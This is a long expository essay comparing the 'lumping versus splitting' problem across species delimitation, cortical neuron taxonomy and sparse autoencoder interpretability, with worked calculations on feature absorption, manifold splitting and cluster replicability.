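Using more DNA does not stop a model from splitting one species into two. Leaché and colleagues simulated two populations that exchanged ten migrants in every generation, enough to make them one species by any definition. In 62.75 per cent of the genes, one copy from each population shared an ancestor more recent than the split, compared with the 63.21 per cent expected for two copies from a single population. A model with two separate species still fitted these data very slightly better than a model with one, so with enough genes, model comparison would favour two species. Adding migration to the model would not prevent this,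 because there really were two populations.

They compare this to tossing a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time. After about 10,000 tosses, a statistical test will usually start to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and after a million it will do so almost every time. More tosses cannot show whether a bias of one percentage point matters. One can instead estimate the bias and apply whatever definition of a biased coin suits the purpose.

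For species, Leaché and colleagues recommended this second approach, at least for populations that live in different places. They used BPP to estimate when populations had split and how large they were, and then calculated a genealogical divergence index (gdi), which Jackson and colleagues had proposed in 2017. Take two copies of a gene from population A and one from population B, and let P be the probability that the two from A coalesce with each other first. If A and B mix freely, each of the three possible pairs is equally likely to be first, so P is 1/3. If they have been apart for a very long time, P is close to 1. The index stretches this range to run from 0 to 1:

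gdi = (3P − 1)/2

If the populations split T generations ago and have exchanged no migrants since, and A has N breeding members, this becomes

gdi = 1 − e^(−T/2N)

Jackson and colleagues suggested that values below 0.2 indicate one species, values above 0.7 indicate two, and values in between are inconclusive. For a population of 10,000, A and B would count as one species until about 4,500 generations after the split and as two after about 24,000.

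The formula also shows the index's main weakness, which is that the result depends on population size. If a few founders had started population A and it had only 1,000 members, it would qualify as a species after 2,400 generations instead of 24,000. If A is much smaller than B, the index can class the two as distinct species when it is calculated with A's size but not when it is calculated with B's. Something close to this happened in a simulation of five populations, four of which exchanged migrants and belonged to one species. BPP's comparison of models strongly favoured five species. The index correctly merged the four, but it classed the fifth as either clearly distinct or undecided, depending on which population's size was used.

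Leaché and colleagues then reanalysed real data on North American ground skinks, pitcher plants and humans. BPP's comparison of models had counted every population in each data set as a separate species, including the four human populations. The index gave no support for more than one species in any of the three data sets. The human data are a useful check on the simulations because the organisms are real and the right answer is known. *Phylogenetics in space* cites another study of real organisms, which found that coalescent methods split geographically widespread species too finely.

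Sukumaran, Holder and Knowles (2021), in *Incorporating the speciation process into species delimitation*, objected that the cut-offs for the index came from a few data sets and had no basis in theory. Their program, DELINEATE, models speciation as a drawn-out process. It starts from a tree of populations, which a program like BPP can supply. The taxonomist states which species some of the populations belong to, and DELINEATE uses these examples to estimate σ, the rate at which populations complete speciation. It then calculates the probability of each way of assigning the remaining populations to species. The examples must include at least two populations of the same species and two of different species, because otherwise the estimated rate is zero or infinity.

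Two taxonomists with different ideas of a species can therefore get different counts from the same DNA. Sukumaran and colleagues see this as an advantage. They consider delimitation with BPP equally subjective, because it treats any detectable barrier to gene flow as a species boundary, a choice its users may not notice they have made.

In simulations where speciation was slow and only five populations lacked a label, DELINEATE placed all five correctly in almost 80 per cent of runs with 20 populations and in 96 per cent of runs with 80. It rarely placed all five correctly when populations turned into species nearly as fast as they formed. Sukumaran and colleagues also gave it the true speciation rate but no labelled populations. It then ranked the correct answer first in only 1.2 per cent of runs, according to the paper's results section, or 8 per cent, according to its discussion. The correct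 answer was usually in the set of answers with a combined probability of 95 per cent, but half of these sets contained more than 16,000 answers.

The simulated species came from the same model of speciation that DELINEATE assumes, so the good results show only that the program works if that model is right. The objection that new species do not appear in a single generation applies to this model as much as to the 2017 study. Both sides now accept that genetic data can reveal populations reliably, and that someone has to add a criterion or some examples to get from populations to species.

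### Two bell curves and 32,571 neurons

Neuroscientists have a more basic difficulty, because the groups they propose may not be separate populations in their measurements. Suppose two equally common types of neuron differ in the average total length of their dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Within each type, the lengths follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation. A histogram of all the neurons shows the sum of the two curves.

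The number of peaks in this sum depends on how the curves bend halfway between the means. A bell curve bends downward, like the top of a hill, within one standard deviation of its mean, and upward, like the foot of the hill, beyond that. If the halfway point is more than one standard deviation from each mean, both curves bend upward there, so their sum dips there, with a peak on either side. If it is closer, both bend downward and the sum has a single peak in the middle. The histogram therefore has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart.

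An algorithm set to find two groups will return two whether or not the neurons form two types. For example, if dendrite length follows a single bell curve, scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, k-means cuts the curve at 0 and returns groups with means of about −0.8 and 0.8. Every neuron in one group has shorter dendrites than every neuron in the other, so a table of the results would look like good evidence for two types.

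The opposite mistake, taking two types for one, is also possible. When the means are −1 and 1 and the standard deviation is 1, the dip has just disappeared, but there are still two types, and dividing the neurons at 0 would classify 84 per cent of them correctly. With enough neurons, a statistician could still detect the two types by showing that two bell curves fit the data better than one. But this assumes that each type follows a bell curve exactly. A single type with a lopsided distribution would also fit two curves better than one, and, as with the coin, a large enough sample would make the difference significant.

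Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology*, used two such curves to introduce a test on real neurons. Earlier studies had sorted the excitatory neurons of the cortex, which make up most of its cells, into nine to 19 types by shape. Weis and colleagues asked whether such types were separate clusters or sections of a continuum. They extracted the dendrites of 32,571 excitatory neurons, as branching skeletons, from an electron-microscope reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex.

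The researchers trained a neural network to describe each neuron's skeleton with 32 numbers, rather than choosing in advance which aspects of shape to measure. They trained it to produce similar numbers for two altered versions of the same neuron, for example one rotated about its vertical axis and one with some branches missing. As a result, neurons with similar shapes also got similar numbers.

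Weis and colleagues then made artificial data to compare with the real data. They fitted 20 clusters to the neurons and kept the clusters' centres and relative sizes, but replaced the real variation within each cluster with random variation that was equal in all directions. By changing the amount of this variation, they could produce anything from 20 isolated clusters to a nearly continuous cloud. They also made versions with 10 and 40 clusters.

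They first tested whether repeated clustering gave consistent results. They clustered each data set many times from random starting points, with different numbers of clusters, and measured the agreement between runs with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. When the variance within the artificial clusters was 0.1 or less, agreement reached at least 0.85 at the correct number of clusters, so that number stood out. When the variance was above 0.5, agreement fell as the number of clusters rose, and no number stood out. No number stood out for the real neurons either. With 20 clusters, agreement between runs on the real neurons was 0.63, close to the 0.62 for artificial data with a variance of 0.5.

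In a second test, Weis and colleagues looked for gaps between neighbouring clusters. For each pair, they placed the neurons along the line joining the two centres and calculated the dip statistic, which measures how far a distribution departs from having a single peak. Clusters from layers 2 to 4 of the cortex showed no clear gaps, and the boundaries between them seemed more or less arbitrary. The L5 ET cells were separated from their neighbours, as were two unusual groups in layer 6, one of them made up of cells that are upside down compared with most others. Whether to lump or split can therefore depend on the part of the cortex.

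The results did not change when the team used another training objective or the hand-picked measurements of earlier studies, so the continuum is probably not a product of the neural network. Weis and colleagues had built 20 true clusters into the version of the artificial data that most resembled the real neurons, and repeated clustering failed to find them. The test shows that dendrite shape alone cannot establish types in most of the cortex, but it does not rule out that types exist. Weis and colleagues say that other properties of the neurons might separate them.

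### Why an SAE may absorb a feature

BPP overcounts species because its model does not include populations within a species. An SAE's training objective can also produce the wrong units, and absorption, mentioned earlier, is the easiest case to work through.

In a hypothetical example, a network represents two features by perpendicular vectors of length one. The general feature is "begins with S" and the specific one is "is the word *short*", so the specific feature never occurs without the general one. The general feature occurs alone in 30 per cent of inputs and together with the specific one in 10 per cent, and each feature has strength 1 when present.

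If an SAE gives each feature its own latent, the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activations, is 1 when the general feature occurs alone and 2 when both occur. Alternatively, the second latent could point in the combined direction, halfway between the two features, and the first latent could stay inactive whenever the second is active. The sum of two perpendicular directions of length one has length √2, so the second latent needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, to reproduce both features.

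| Input | Frequency | Penalty with separate latents | Penalty with an absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| General feature alone | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Both features | 10% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.44 |

Both solutions reconstruct every activation exactly, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and it is about 12 per cent lower with absorption. The weight λ multiplies both averages, so making it smaller does not change which is lower. An SAE that penalised the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations would favour absorption more strongly, with an average of 0.4 active latents against 0.5. The encoder can implement absorption by having the first latent read the general direction minus the specific one, which gives 1 for most words beginning with S and 0 for "short".

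If someone labels the first latent "begins with S", the label will then have an exception that does not appear in the top passages. In this calculation, two latents are enough only because the specific feature never occurs without the general one. If it did, the combined direction would add the general feature where it was absent. A third latent would solve that problem, so a wider SAE can give frequent combinations their own latents even when neither feature contains the other.

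*A is for Absorption* (2024) tested the prediction with four artificial features, one present in 25 per cent of inputs and the others in 5 per cent each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned exactly one latent for each. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the SAE absorbed it. Changing which features occurred together was enough to cause this, without any change in their directions. Researchers have since measured absorption in language models, where they do not know the true features in advance.

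Two papers from September 2026 address when absorption should occur. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a formula for when an SAE achieves a lower loss by merging related features into a shared direction. The formula roughly matched the behaviour of trained SAEs in 12 of 16 artificial settings. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 3,300 training runs on known features, with 20 random starts for each combination of 11 degrees of nesting, five penalties and three sizes. It also notes that training may not reach the solution with the lowest loss. A calculation like the one in the table therefore shows what the objective rewards, but a particular run may reach a different solution, possibly a worse one.

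Larger simulations suggest that SAEs can miss almost all the right features and still look successful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes artificial activations with 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 features with random directions. Three common types of SAE explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance, yet hardly any of the true features had a latent pointing the same way. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them, but only under one of the two sets of conditions tested. This is a hard problem, with 32 features for every dimension, and the results might have been better on an easier one. Even so, a researcher working with real activations would have seen only the reconstruction score and could not have detected the failure from it.

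The scoring method also affects whether splitting counts as an error. A score based only on the latent nearest to each true feature can be perfect even when the SAE has split one feature among ten similar latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) therefore includes a score called feature uniqueness, which matches each latent to the true feature it most resembles, then divides the number of distinct features matched by the number of latents. If ten latents match only six features, the score is 0.6.

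### Breaking up a curve

So far each feature has been either present or absent, or has varied in strength along one direction. Some properties have more structure. Temperatures run from cold to hot, and the days of the week form a cycle. A network may represent such a property as a curve or surface in activation space, which researchers call a manifold. An SAE can describe a manifold only with straight directions, and it can use few or many of them.

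A circle shows why many may be cheaper. Suppose that the activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and that n latents (four or more) point outward from its centre at equal intervals. Any point on the circle is a weighted sum of the two latents on either side of it. Averaged over the whole circle, the weights add up to

(n/π) tan(π/n)

This is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24, so each increase in width lowers the sparsity penalty a little, even though the circle has no gaps at which to divide it. With more than four latents, an actual encoder can only approximate these weights. But Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw the same pattern when they trained SAEs on a circle. The SAEs covered it with more and more latents, each active on a shorter arc, and the benefit could continue up to dozens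 of latents before levelling off.

When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped subdividing the shape early. One likely reason is that a latent becomes active when the activation reaches far enough in its direction. On a circle, a high threshold confines the latent to a short arc. Points twice as far out pass the same threshold over a much wider angle, so the latent can no longer single out one arc.

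Subdividing one feature can also leave others without latents, because an SAE has a limited number of them. Suppose a curved feature occurs in 10 per cent of inputs and one more latent would lower its loss by 0.001 when it occurs. The average loss would then fall by 0.0001. If λ is 0.1, adding a latent for a simple feature that has none and occurs once in 20,000 inputs would lower the average loss by only 0.000045. Training should therefore divide the common feature further and leave the rare one out. In one calculation by Michaud and colleagues, with a single curved feature among many simple ones, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. Almost all the other latents went to the curved feature.

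This is a more serious error than the one BPP makes. When BPP splits a species into its populations, it still finds the other species. An SAE in this situation would report too many units for common properties and none for some rare ones, and a safety team might care most about the rare ones.

Whether an SAE represents a shape as a whole or in parts can also depend on how many latents the researcher allows to be active at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained SAEs with 512 latents on artificial activations in 128 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of points from a few known shapes, which included spheres, rings and Möbius strips. When very few latents could be active, the SAEs split each shape into parts and represented them with unrelated latents. When about four could be active, the same small group of latents was active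 at every point on a shape and described the whole of it. When many could be active, redundant latents with overlapping ranges covered each shape, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

They also grouped the latents according to which ones tended to be active on the same inputs and which tended to exclude each other. In the artificial data, these groups matched the original shapes, even for SAEs that had not captured any shape cleanly. Grouping latents with similar directions was not always enough, so the activity patterns contained information that the directions did not. This method splits first and lumps afterwards, much as Leaché and colleagues used BPP to find populations and then used an index to merge them.

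### Whether real data resemble the simulated data

A simulation shows what a method does to a certain kind of data, but researchers still have to show that the real data are of that kind. Weis and colleagues handled this better than most because they built their artificial neurons from the real ones and compared the two on the same statistics. But they made the artificial clusters round, and real cell types could be elongated or curved.

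The choice of artificial data can determine which SAE looks best, because whoever makes the data has to choose how the features are arranged, and each arrangement favours some designs. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each common design works well only if the features have a particular arrangement. SAEs with ReLU need features that a flat boundary can separate. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents, need features that differ in angle and all take up the same number of dimensions. In tests on artificial data and on real activations, SAEs missed features that did not meet these conditions. Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE to handle features that a flat boundary cannot separate and features that take up different numbers of dimensions, and it found features that the others had missed.

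Most of these tests also assume that activations are sums of sparse features. If an SAE fails on such data, that is strong evidence against it, because the data fit the assumptions behind its design. Success is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether a real network contains such features.

There is some direct evidence that the curved shapes exist outside simulations. Bhalla and colleagues gave a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, sentences that differed only in an age, a temperature, a day or a colour, and found that the activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, so the model seems to use the curve. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, reports that SAEs trained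 on real activations mostly show dilution. In one example, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of a temperature curve, and a latent about extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the model represents temperature as a single scale.

It is less clear whether a few common curves do use up most of an SAE, which would be the worst case. Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of this in SAEs trained on language and vision models. If many latents crowded onto one curve, neighbouring latents should point in almost the same direction. They found some differences between the two kinds of model but could not settle the question. The answer depends on how often each feature occurs in a real network and what shape it has, which researchers train SAEs partly to find out.

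## Counts of neuron types and species as data grew

Nobody knows in advance how many types of neuron a brain contains, so neuroscientists have to judge each new count against earlier ones. The clearest series of counts is for the somatostatin interneurons of the mouse cortex, inhibitory cells that contain the signalling molecule somatostatin and make up the Sst group in the atlases. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* (Agmon and Barth, 2024) traces the number of proposed types from three to 73 over about a decade.

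### From three types to 73

Anatomists had noticed some of this variety long before sequencing. In 1889 Carlo Martinotti described cells whose axons (output fibres) climb to the top layer of the cortex, and researchers later found that such cells contain somatostatin. Other somatostatin cells send their axons to layer 4 instead, or over long distances to other cortical areas. Three lines of mice, each with a fluorescent protein in a different subset of the cells, let laboratories study the same subset repeatedly. Then a more versatile line gave experimenters control of all somatostatin cells at once, and many researchers lumped the cells together simply by using this convenient tool. More than 560 published studies have used it, and Agmon and Barth think this made the differences among the cells harder to recognise.

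Once sequencing began, the count rose quickly. The review *Revealing cellular and molecular complexity of the central nervous system* gives the number of cells in the first two studies, and Science in Seattle gives the number for the fourth.

| Tissue | Cells | Somatostatin types | Types found in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatosensory cortex and part of the hippocampus | 3,005 | 3 | not given separately |
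| Visual cortex | 1,679 | 6 | 6 |
| Visual cortex and a motor area | 23,822 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Whole cortex and hippocampal formation | over 1.3 million | 45 | 31 |
| Whole brain | about 4 million | 73 | 38 |

Any two of these studies differ in more than one respect, but the table gives a rough idea of how much new tissue, more cells and finer clustering contributed to each rise. The second study found twice as many types as the first, with little more than half the cells and less tissue. The most likely reasons are a larger share of interneurons in the sample, more genes detected in each cell, and finer clustering. The count then rose to about 20 with 14 times as many cells and a second cortical area. The extra area can't have contributed much, because nearly all the types of inhibitory neuron occurred in both areas, and a study of the primary motor cortex alone also found about 20.

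Much of the next rise came from sampling new tissue. *A taxonomy of transcriptomic cell types across the isocortex and hippocampal formation* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2021) reports 45 types, 14 of them found only in the hippocampus. In the whole-brain atlas, 35 of the 73 types lie mainly outside the cortex. The cortical count therefore went from six to about 20, then 31, then 38. The last two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 31 include types shared with the hippocampus and the later atlas moved one group to another subclass. Still, tripling the number of cells added only about a fifth to the cortical count. Growth within the cortex has been slowing, although Agmon and Barth call the growth of the total exponential.

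Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of cell number in *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex* by taking random samples of different sizes from each of their datasets and clustering them with the same settings. Each doubling of the sample added a similar number of neuron clusters, but few more appeared beyond about 80,000 cells. A larger sample can therefore raise the count even if nobody decides to split more finely, whereas an SAE has more latents only if someone makes it wider.

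### Flowers, leaves and rare cells

The 2021 taxonomy of cortex and hippocampus also introduced supertypes, which grouped the 45 somatostatin types into 12. Two of these supertypes occur only in the hippocampus. Agmon and Barth argue that the other ten are the lowest useful level of classification for the cortex.

Agmon and Barth argue that experimenters classify neurons to simplify their data, and that anyone dividing a sample of recorded cells among 73 types, or even 38, might as well treat each cell as unique. They also doubt that the finer types are real, because nobody has reported functional differences between them, and slight differences in gene expression could reflect a cell's depth in the cortex, its recent activity, or the state of the animal's brain when researchers took the tissue. The ten supertypes, however, agree fairly well with 13 types defined by Patch-seq.

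Agmon and Barth compare classifying neurons to classifying plants. Nearly all plants in the mustard family have flowers with four sepals, four petals and six stamens. Their leaves vary widely between species, and even within a species they may be smaller in the sun than in the shade. Botanists since Linnaeus have therefore classified plants mainly by their flowers. Agmon and Barth suspect that the recent neuron taxonomies pay too much attention to traits that vary the way leaves do.

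The analogy is helpful, but it doesn't identify the genes that correspond to flowers. The lack of known functional differences is also weak evidence while so few researchers can look for them. To find out what a type does, an experimenter needs a mouse line or virus that targets only that type. Agmon and Barth list suitable mouse lines for only five of the ten cortical supertypes and consider the shortage of such tools a serious obstacle to classification.

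The whole-brain atlas provides a partial check on their concern about brain states. Yao and colleagues collected about 1.1 million cells during the dark phase of the animals' day, when body-clock genes are more active in most of the brain. About 335 of the 5,322 clusters contained no dark-phase cells, but no cluster contained only dark-phase cells. If the time of day had split types in two, some clusters should have contained only dark-phase cells. A cell's recent activity could still split types in this way.

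Splitters can answer that small samples were bound to miss rare types. If a type makes up one cell in 10,000, a random sample of 1,679 cells has about a 15 per cent chance of including one, while a sample of 1.3 million should include about 130. Some rare types are also almost certainly real. Neuroscientists had described the sparse somatostatin cells with long-range axons as a distinct population before the large sequencing studies found them again. Five small clusters in the mouse atlas contain cells from only one sex, four from males and one from females. Nearly all the other clusters contain cells from both, so these five are unlikely to be accidents of the clustering.

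However, rarity justifies only some of the new types. A cluster of cells that earlier samples missed is a discovery, but splitting a group of cells that researchers had already sampled in their thousands needs some other justification.

### Where the atlases stopped

The number of clusters in the mouse atlas depends on its stopping rule, which usually required at least eight genes to distinguish any two clusters. A gene counted only if its expression differed at least twofold between the two clusters. In addition, if 60 per cent of the cells in one cluster expressed the gene, fewer than 18 per cent of the cells in the other could express it.

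These proportions do not increase with sample size, which limits how much splitting more data alone can cause. But each gene's contribution to the score also depends on statistical significance, up to a cap, so a small cluster becomes easier to separate as researchers collect more of its cells. The rule ensures that an analyst can tell two clusters apart, but it doesn't require a gap between them.

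The corresponding human atlas draws on more than 3.3 million cells from over 100 places in three adult brains. *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)*, a conference report, describes its broadest level, which has 31 superclusters. Below these are 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. The human and mouse teams sampled and clustered their cells differently, so the smaller human total does not show that humans have fewer types. The word "cluster" is also misleading, since the 461 human clusters are closer in number to the 338 mouse subclasses than to the 5,322 mouse clusters.

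More recent work has extended or corrected the atlases. Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*, mapped the density of cell types across the mouse brain, with types defined by gene expression, shape and electrical behaviour. *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass* (2026) reassigned a whole subclass after a comparison between species, so the upper levels of the classification are open to revision too. In September 2026, Kampa and Maffei, in *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, still called the definition of a cell type unresolved, and noted that research groups and analytical pipelines sometimes produce inconsistent classifications.

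### Finding the same clusters twice

Researchers can deal with such inconsistency by checking whether a cluster from one dataset turns up in another. Crow, Paul and colleagues (2018) introduced a method for this, called MetaNeighbor, in *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data*. It starts with datasets whose cells already have type labels, and measures how similar each cell's gene expression is to every other cell's. The analyst then hides the labels in one dataset and scores each of its cells by its similarity to the cells of a given type in the other datasets. If the hidden dataset also contains that type, the cells belonging to it should get the highest scores. The result, called the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the type scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. A value of 1 means that every member outscores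 every non-member, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Crow and colleagues applied the method to three studies that had divided mouse interneurons into 45 types between them. They matched 24 of these, which formed 11 shared types. Two of the studies had defined their types by clustering. The third had used genetic methods to pick out six groups of cells with known shapes and electrical behaviour. All six had a match in the clustered data, which is better evidence than agreement between two clusterings.

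Unmatched types are harder to interpret. Nearly all the Pvalb types in one study resembled a single, broader Pvalb type in another, with AUROCs above 0.9. A lumper and a splitter could get this result from identical cells, so the 21 unmatched types were not necessarily spurious.

The motor cortex study compared seven gene-expression datasets, made from whole cells or nuclei with several sequencing methods. Clustering all seven together gave 116 types. When the team clustered each dataset separately, 70 clusters replicated across at least two datasets with an AUROC above 0.7. The median score was above 0.8 when the team divided the cells into fewer than 50 clusters, and around 0.7 with 50 to 120 clusters.

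The same team used cross-validation to look for overclustering, which means dividing cells more finely than the data justify. They grouped the cells using one set of genes. They then calculated each cluster's average for the remaining genes in some of the cells, and used those averages to predict the same genes in the other cells. As the number of clusters increases, the prediction error should fall at first because the averages capture more of the real differences between cells, then rise because each average rests on so few cells that it partly reflects noise.

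The curve had a minimum, but it was broad and flat, so no single number of clusters was clearly best. Most of the datasets supported about 100 clusters or more, and the largest supported up to about 600. A stricter test, which formed the clusters from several datasets together, supported at most about 100.

Cross-validation can support a large number of clusters even if there are no types at all. Suppose that cells are spread evenly along a gradient of length L, and that an analyst divides it into k equal segments. Using a segment's average to predict a cell's position gives a mean squared error of L²/12k². If there are n cells and the measurement noise has variance σ², each average is based on n/k cells, which adds an error of about kσ²/n. The total is smallest when

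k = (nL²/6σ²)^(1/3)

If the noise has a standard deviation equal to L, the best number of segments is 10 for 6,000 cells and 100 for 6 million, assuming other genes place each cell in the right segment. The data justify the finer division in that it gives better predictions, but every boundary is arbitrary. The motor cortex team thought that some of their finest clusters probably divided continuous variation within a type, and concluded that the data supported anywhere from about 30 to 116 types.

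Replication was weaker still between two whole-brain atlases. A second team had independently sorted 4.4 million nuclei from mouse brains into 5,030 clusters, close to the 5,322 of Yao and colleagues. French, Suresh and Gillis (2025) compared the two sets using MetaNeighbor in *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*. They found 2,009 pairs in which each cluster was the other's best match, or about 38 per cent of Yao and colleagues' clusters and 40 per cent of the second team's.

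Almost every cluster had a counterpart with an AUROC above 0.95, but this figure came from comparisons with cells from the whole brain, most of which are very different. French and colleagues also tested whether a cluster's best match in the other atlas could be distinguished from its second best. The average AUROC in this test was about 0.6, and even the 2,009 pairs averaged only a little over 0.65. So the two atlases agree well on the broad group a cell belongs to, but much less well on its exact cluster.

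The matched pairs seem to reflect something real. French and colleagues did not use location to match clusters, yet the two clusters in a pair were centred 0.43 millimetres apart in the brain on average, compared with 0.95 millimetres for the next most similar clusters. Matches were common in the cerebellum and rare in the hypothalamus, which has a much more varied mix of cells. French and colleagues suggest that many small clusters could result from splitting too far. But some could have failed to match because the teams sampled different regions, or because nuclei lack some of the transcripts found in whole cells.

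Replication thus weakens somewhere below the subclasses, and is poor for many of the finest clusters. It is less certain that supertypes are the right place to stop, because French and colleagues compared the atlases only at the cluster level. *Integrated multimodal cell atlas of Alzheimer's disease* (2024) started with 151 types from one area of the human cortex and kept as supertypes the 125 that it could reliably identify again. It later added 14 non-neuronal types or states from the study's own donors. This selection removed only about a sixth of the original types, whereas grouping the mouse somatostatin types into supertypes had reduced 45 to 12. A lumper who cites "the supertype level" therefore needs to specify which study's supertypes they mean.

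### Taxonomic inflation

Taxonomists have had a similar argument about species. Critics speak of "taxonomic inflation" when the number of recognised species rises because taxonomists have moved the boundaries rather than found new organisms. Typically, taxonomists promote known subspecies to full species, sometimes because of small genetic differences. The critics often suspect a conservation motive, since it is easier to win protection for a rare species than for an isolated population of a common one.

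*The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow and colleagues, 2004) compares taxonomists' classifications of the same groups of organisms under the phylogenetic species concept and under other concepts. The phylogenetic concept recognises the smallest groups that share an ancestry and a distinguishing trait, and it gave 48 per cent more species. The organisms were the same, so new discoveries cannot explain the difference. Splitting also leaves each species with a smaller population and range, which can make more species count as endangered without any change in the wild.

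Defenders of the higher counts reply that many splits correct earlier lumping. For much of the twentieth century, for example, most zoologists treated the African forest elephant as a subspecies of the African elephant, until genetic studies showed that it had long been separate from the savanna elephant. In a 2009 paper, *Increasing numbers of bird species result from taxonomic progress, not taxonomic inflation*, George Sangster argued that ornithologists were splitting species because they had more kinds of evidence, not mainly because they had adopted a looser definition.

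The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Agapow and colleagues showed that changing the definition of a species can raise the count by about half, but not how many actual splits resulted from such a change. Finding that out requires examining the evidence behind each split, as Sangster did for birds.

Biologists may also leave well-supported lineages unnamed, as with the spring beauty. Some researchers advise against treating the genetic lineages of the stone moroko, an invasive freshwater fish, as separate taxa, because doing so would not help anyone study or control the invasion. Agmon and Barth make much the same practical objection to dividing somatostatin cells into 73 types.

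## Retraining sparse autoencoders at other sizes and seeds

Interpretability researchers test latents by training several SAEs on the same model and comparing them, much as neuroscientists look for a cluster in a second dataset. Changing the width shows what happens to a latent when the SAE has room for finer divisions, and changing only the seed shows whether the latent reappears.

### One family of latents at three widths

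Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) coined the term "feature splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer language model and followed groups of related latents from one width to the next. One group responded to base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent SAE had one base64 latent, which seemed to be active on every token of such strings. The 4,096-latent SAE had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent SAE had many more.

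One of the three latents responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The digit latent also made the model much less likely to predict another digit. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to how the model's text is split into tokens. Neighbouring digits usually form a single token, so one token of digits rarely follows another. They found no obvious rule for the third latent until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces. Its top examples, unlike those of the other two, contained base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

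Nobody had been looking for different kinds of base64, so this is a good case for splitting. The narrower latents matched real differences in the data, and the digit latent matched a difference in the model's predictions too.

Other families were less tidy. The narrowest SAE had three latents for technical writing, including one for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" more likely. A wider SAE had a latent for "the" in machine learning texts, which instead made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. But the latents did not form a simple tree, because parts of several latents in one SAE could merge into a single latent in the next.

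Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited width would return an idealised set of "true features". Many of these would have similar directions, and a narrow SAE would cover each group of similar features with a single broader latent. If they are right, the choice of width matters less than it seems, because narrow and wide SAEs describe the same features at different levels of detail.

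A lumper could explain the same observations by supposing that the model has fewer, simpler features, and that the sparsity penalty favours narrow latents that combine them. If so, a wider SAE moves away from the true features as it splits latents.

### Stitching two SAEs together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no equally good alternative set), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). Their main experiments used eight SAEs, with widths from 768 to 98,304, trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model.

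"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a narrower SAE is complete by adding latents from a wider one, a method called stitching. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with a term for each latent, so a term from one SAE can be added to another's sum. If the added latent lowers the reconstruction error, it contains information that the narrower SAE lacked. If it raises the error, the narrower SAE already had that information and the sum now counts it twice.

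Testing every combination would have taken too long, so Leask and colleagues instead measured the cosine similarity between the directions that latents add to the reconstruction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents whose similarity to every latent in the narrower SAE was below 0.7 tended to lower the error. The researchers called these novel latents and the rest reconstruction latents.

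Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the SAE of 768. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the narrower SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where this latent was active, the narrower SAE's error was 22 per cent higher than elsewhere, while the wider SAE's was 13 per cent higher. Adding all the novel latents to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. Doubling the width reduced the error by 18 per cent, so about half of that improvement came from information the narrower SAE lacked.

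Leask and colleagues then swapped each group of reconstruction latents for the similar latents in the wider SAE. This nearly always reduced the number of active latents, as expected if the wider SAE expresses much the same information more sparsely. By adding novel latents and then swapping the others, they could turn an SAE of 768 latents step by step into one of 12,288.

Widening an SAE therefore adds some latents for features that the narrower SAE missed, much as small samples miss rare cell types, and others that redivide what it already covered. Biologists try to keep these two kinds of change separate. The experiment also found no natural width at which to stop, since each doubling lowered the error, by 18 per cent at the start of the series and by 6 per cent at the end.

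### Taking Einstein apart

Some reconstruction latents each resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, which ordinary splitting would not explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with coloured shapes. An SAE with six latents, for three colours and three shapes, needs two active latents to describe a blue square, while an SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Sparsity therefore favours the nine-latent SAE, although it represents no information that the six-latent SAE lacks.

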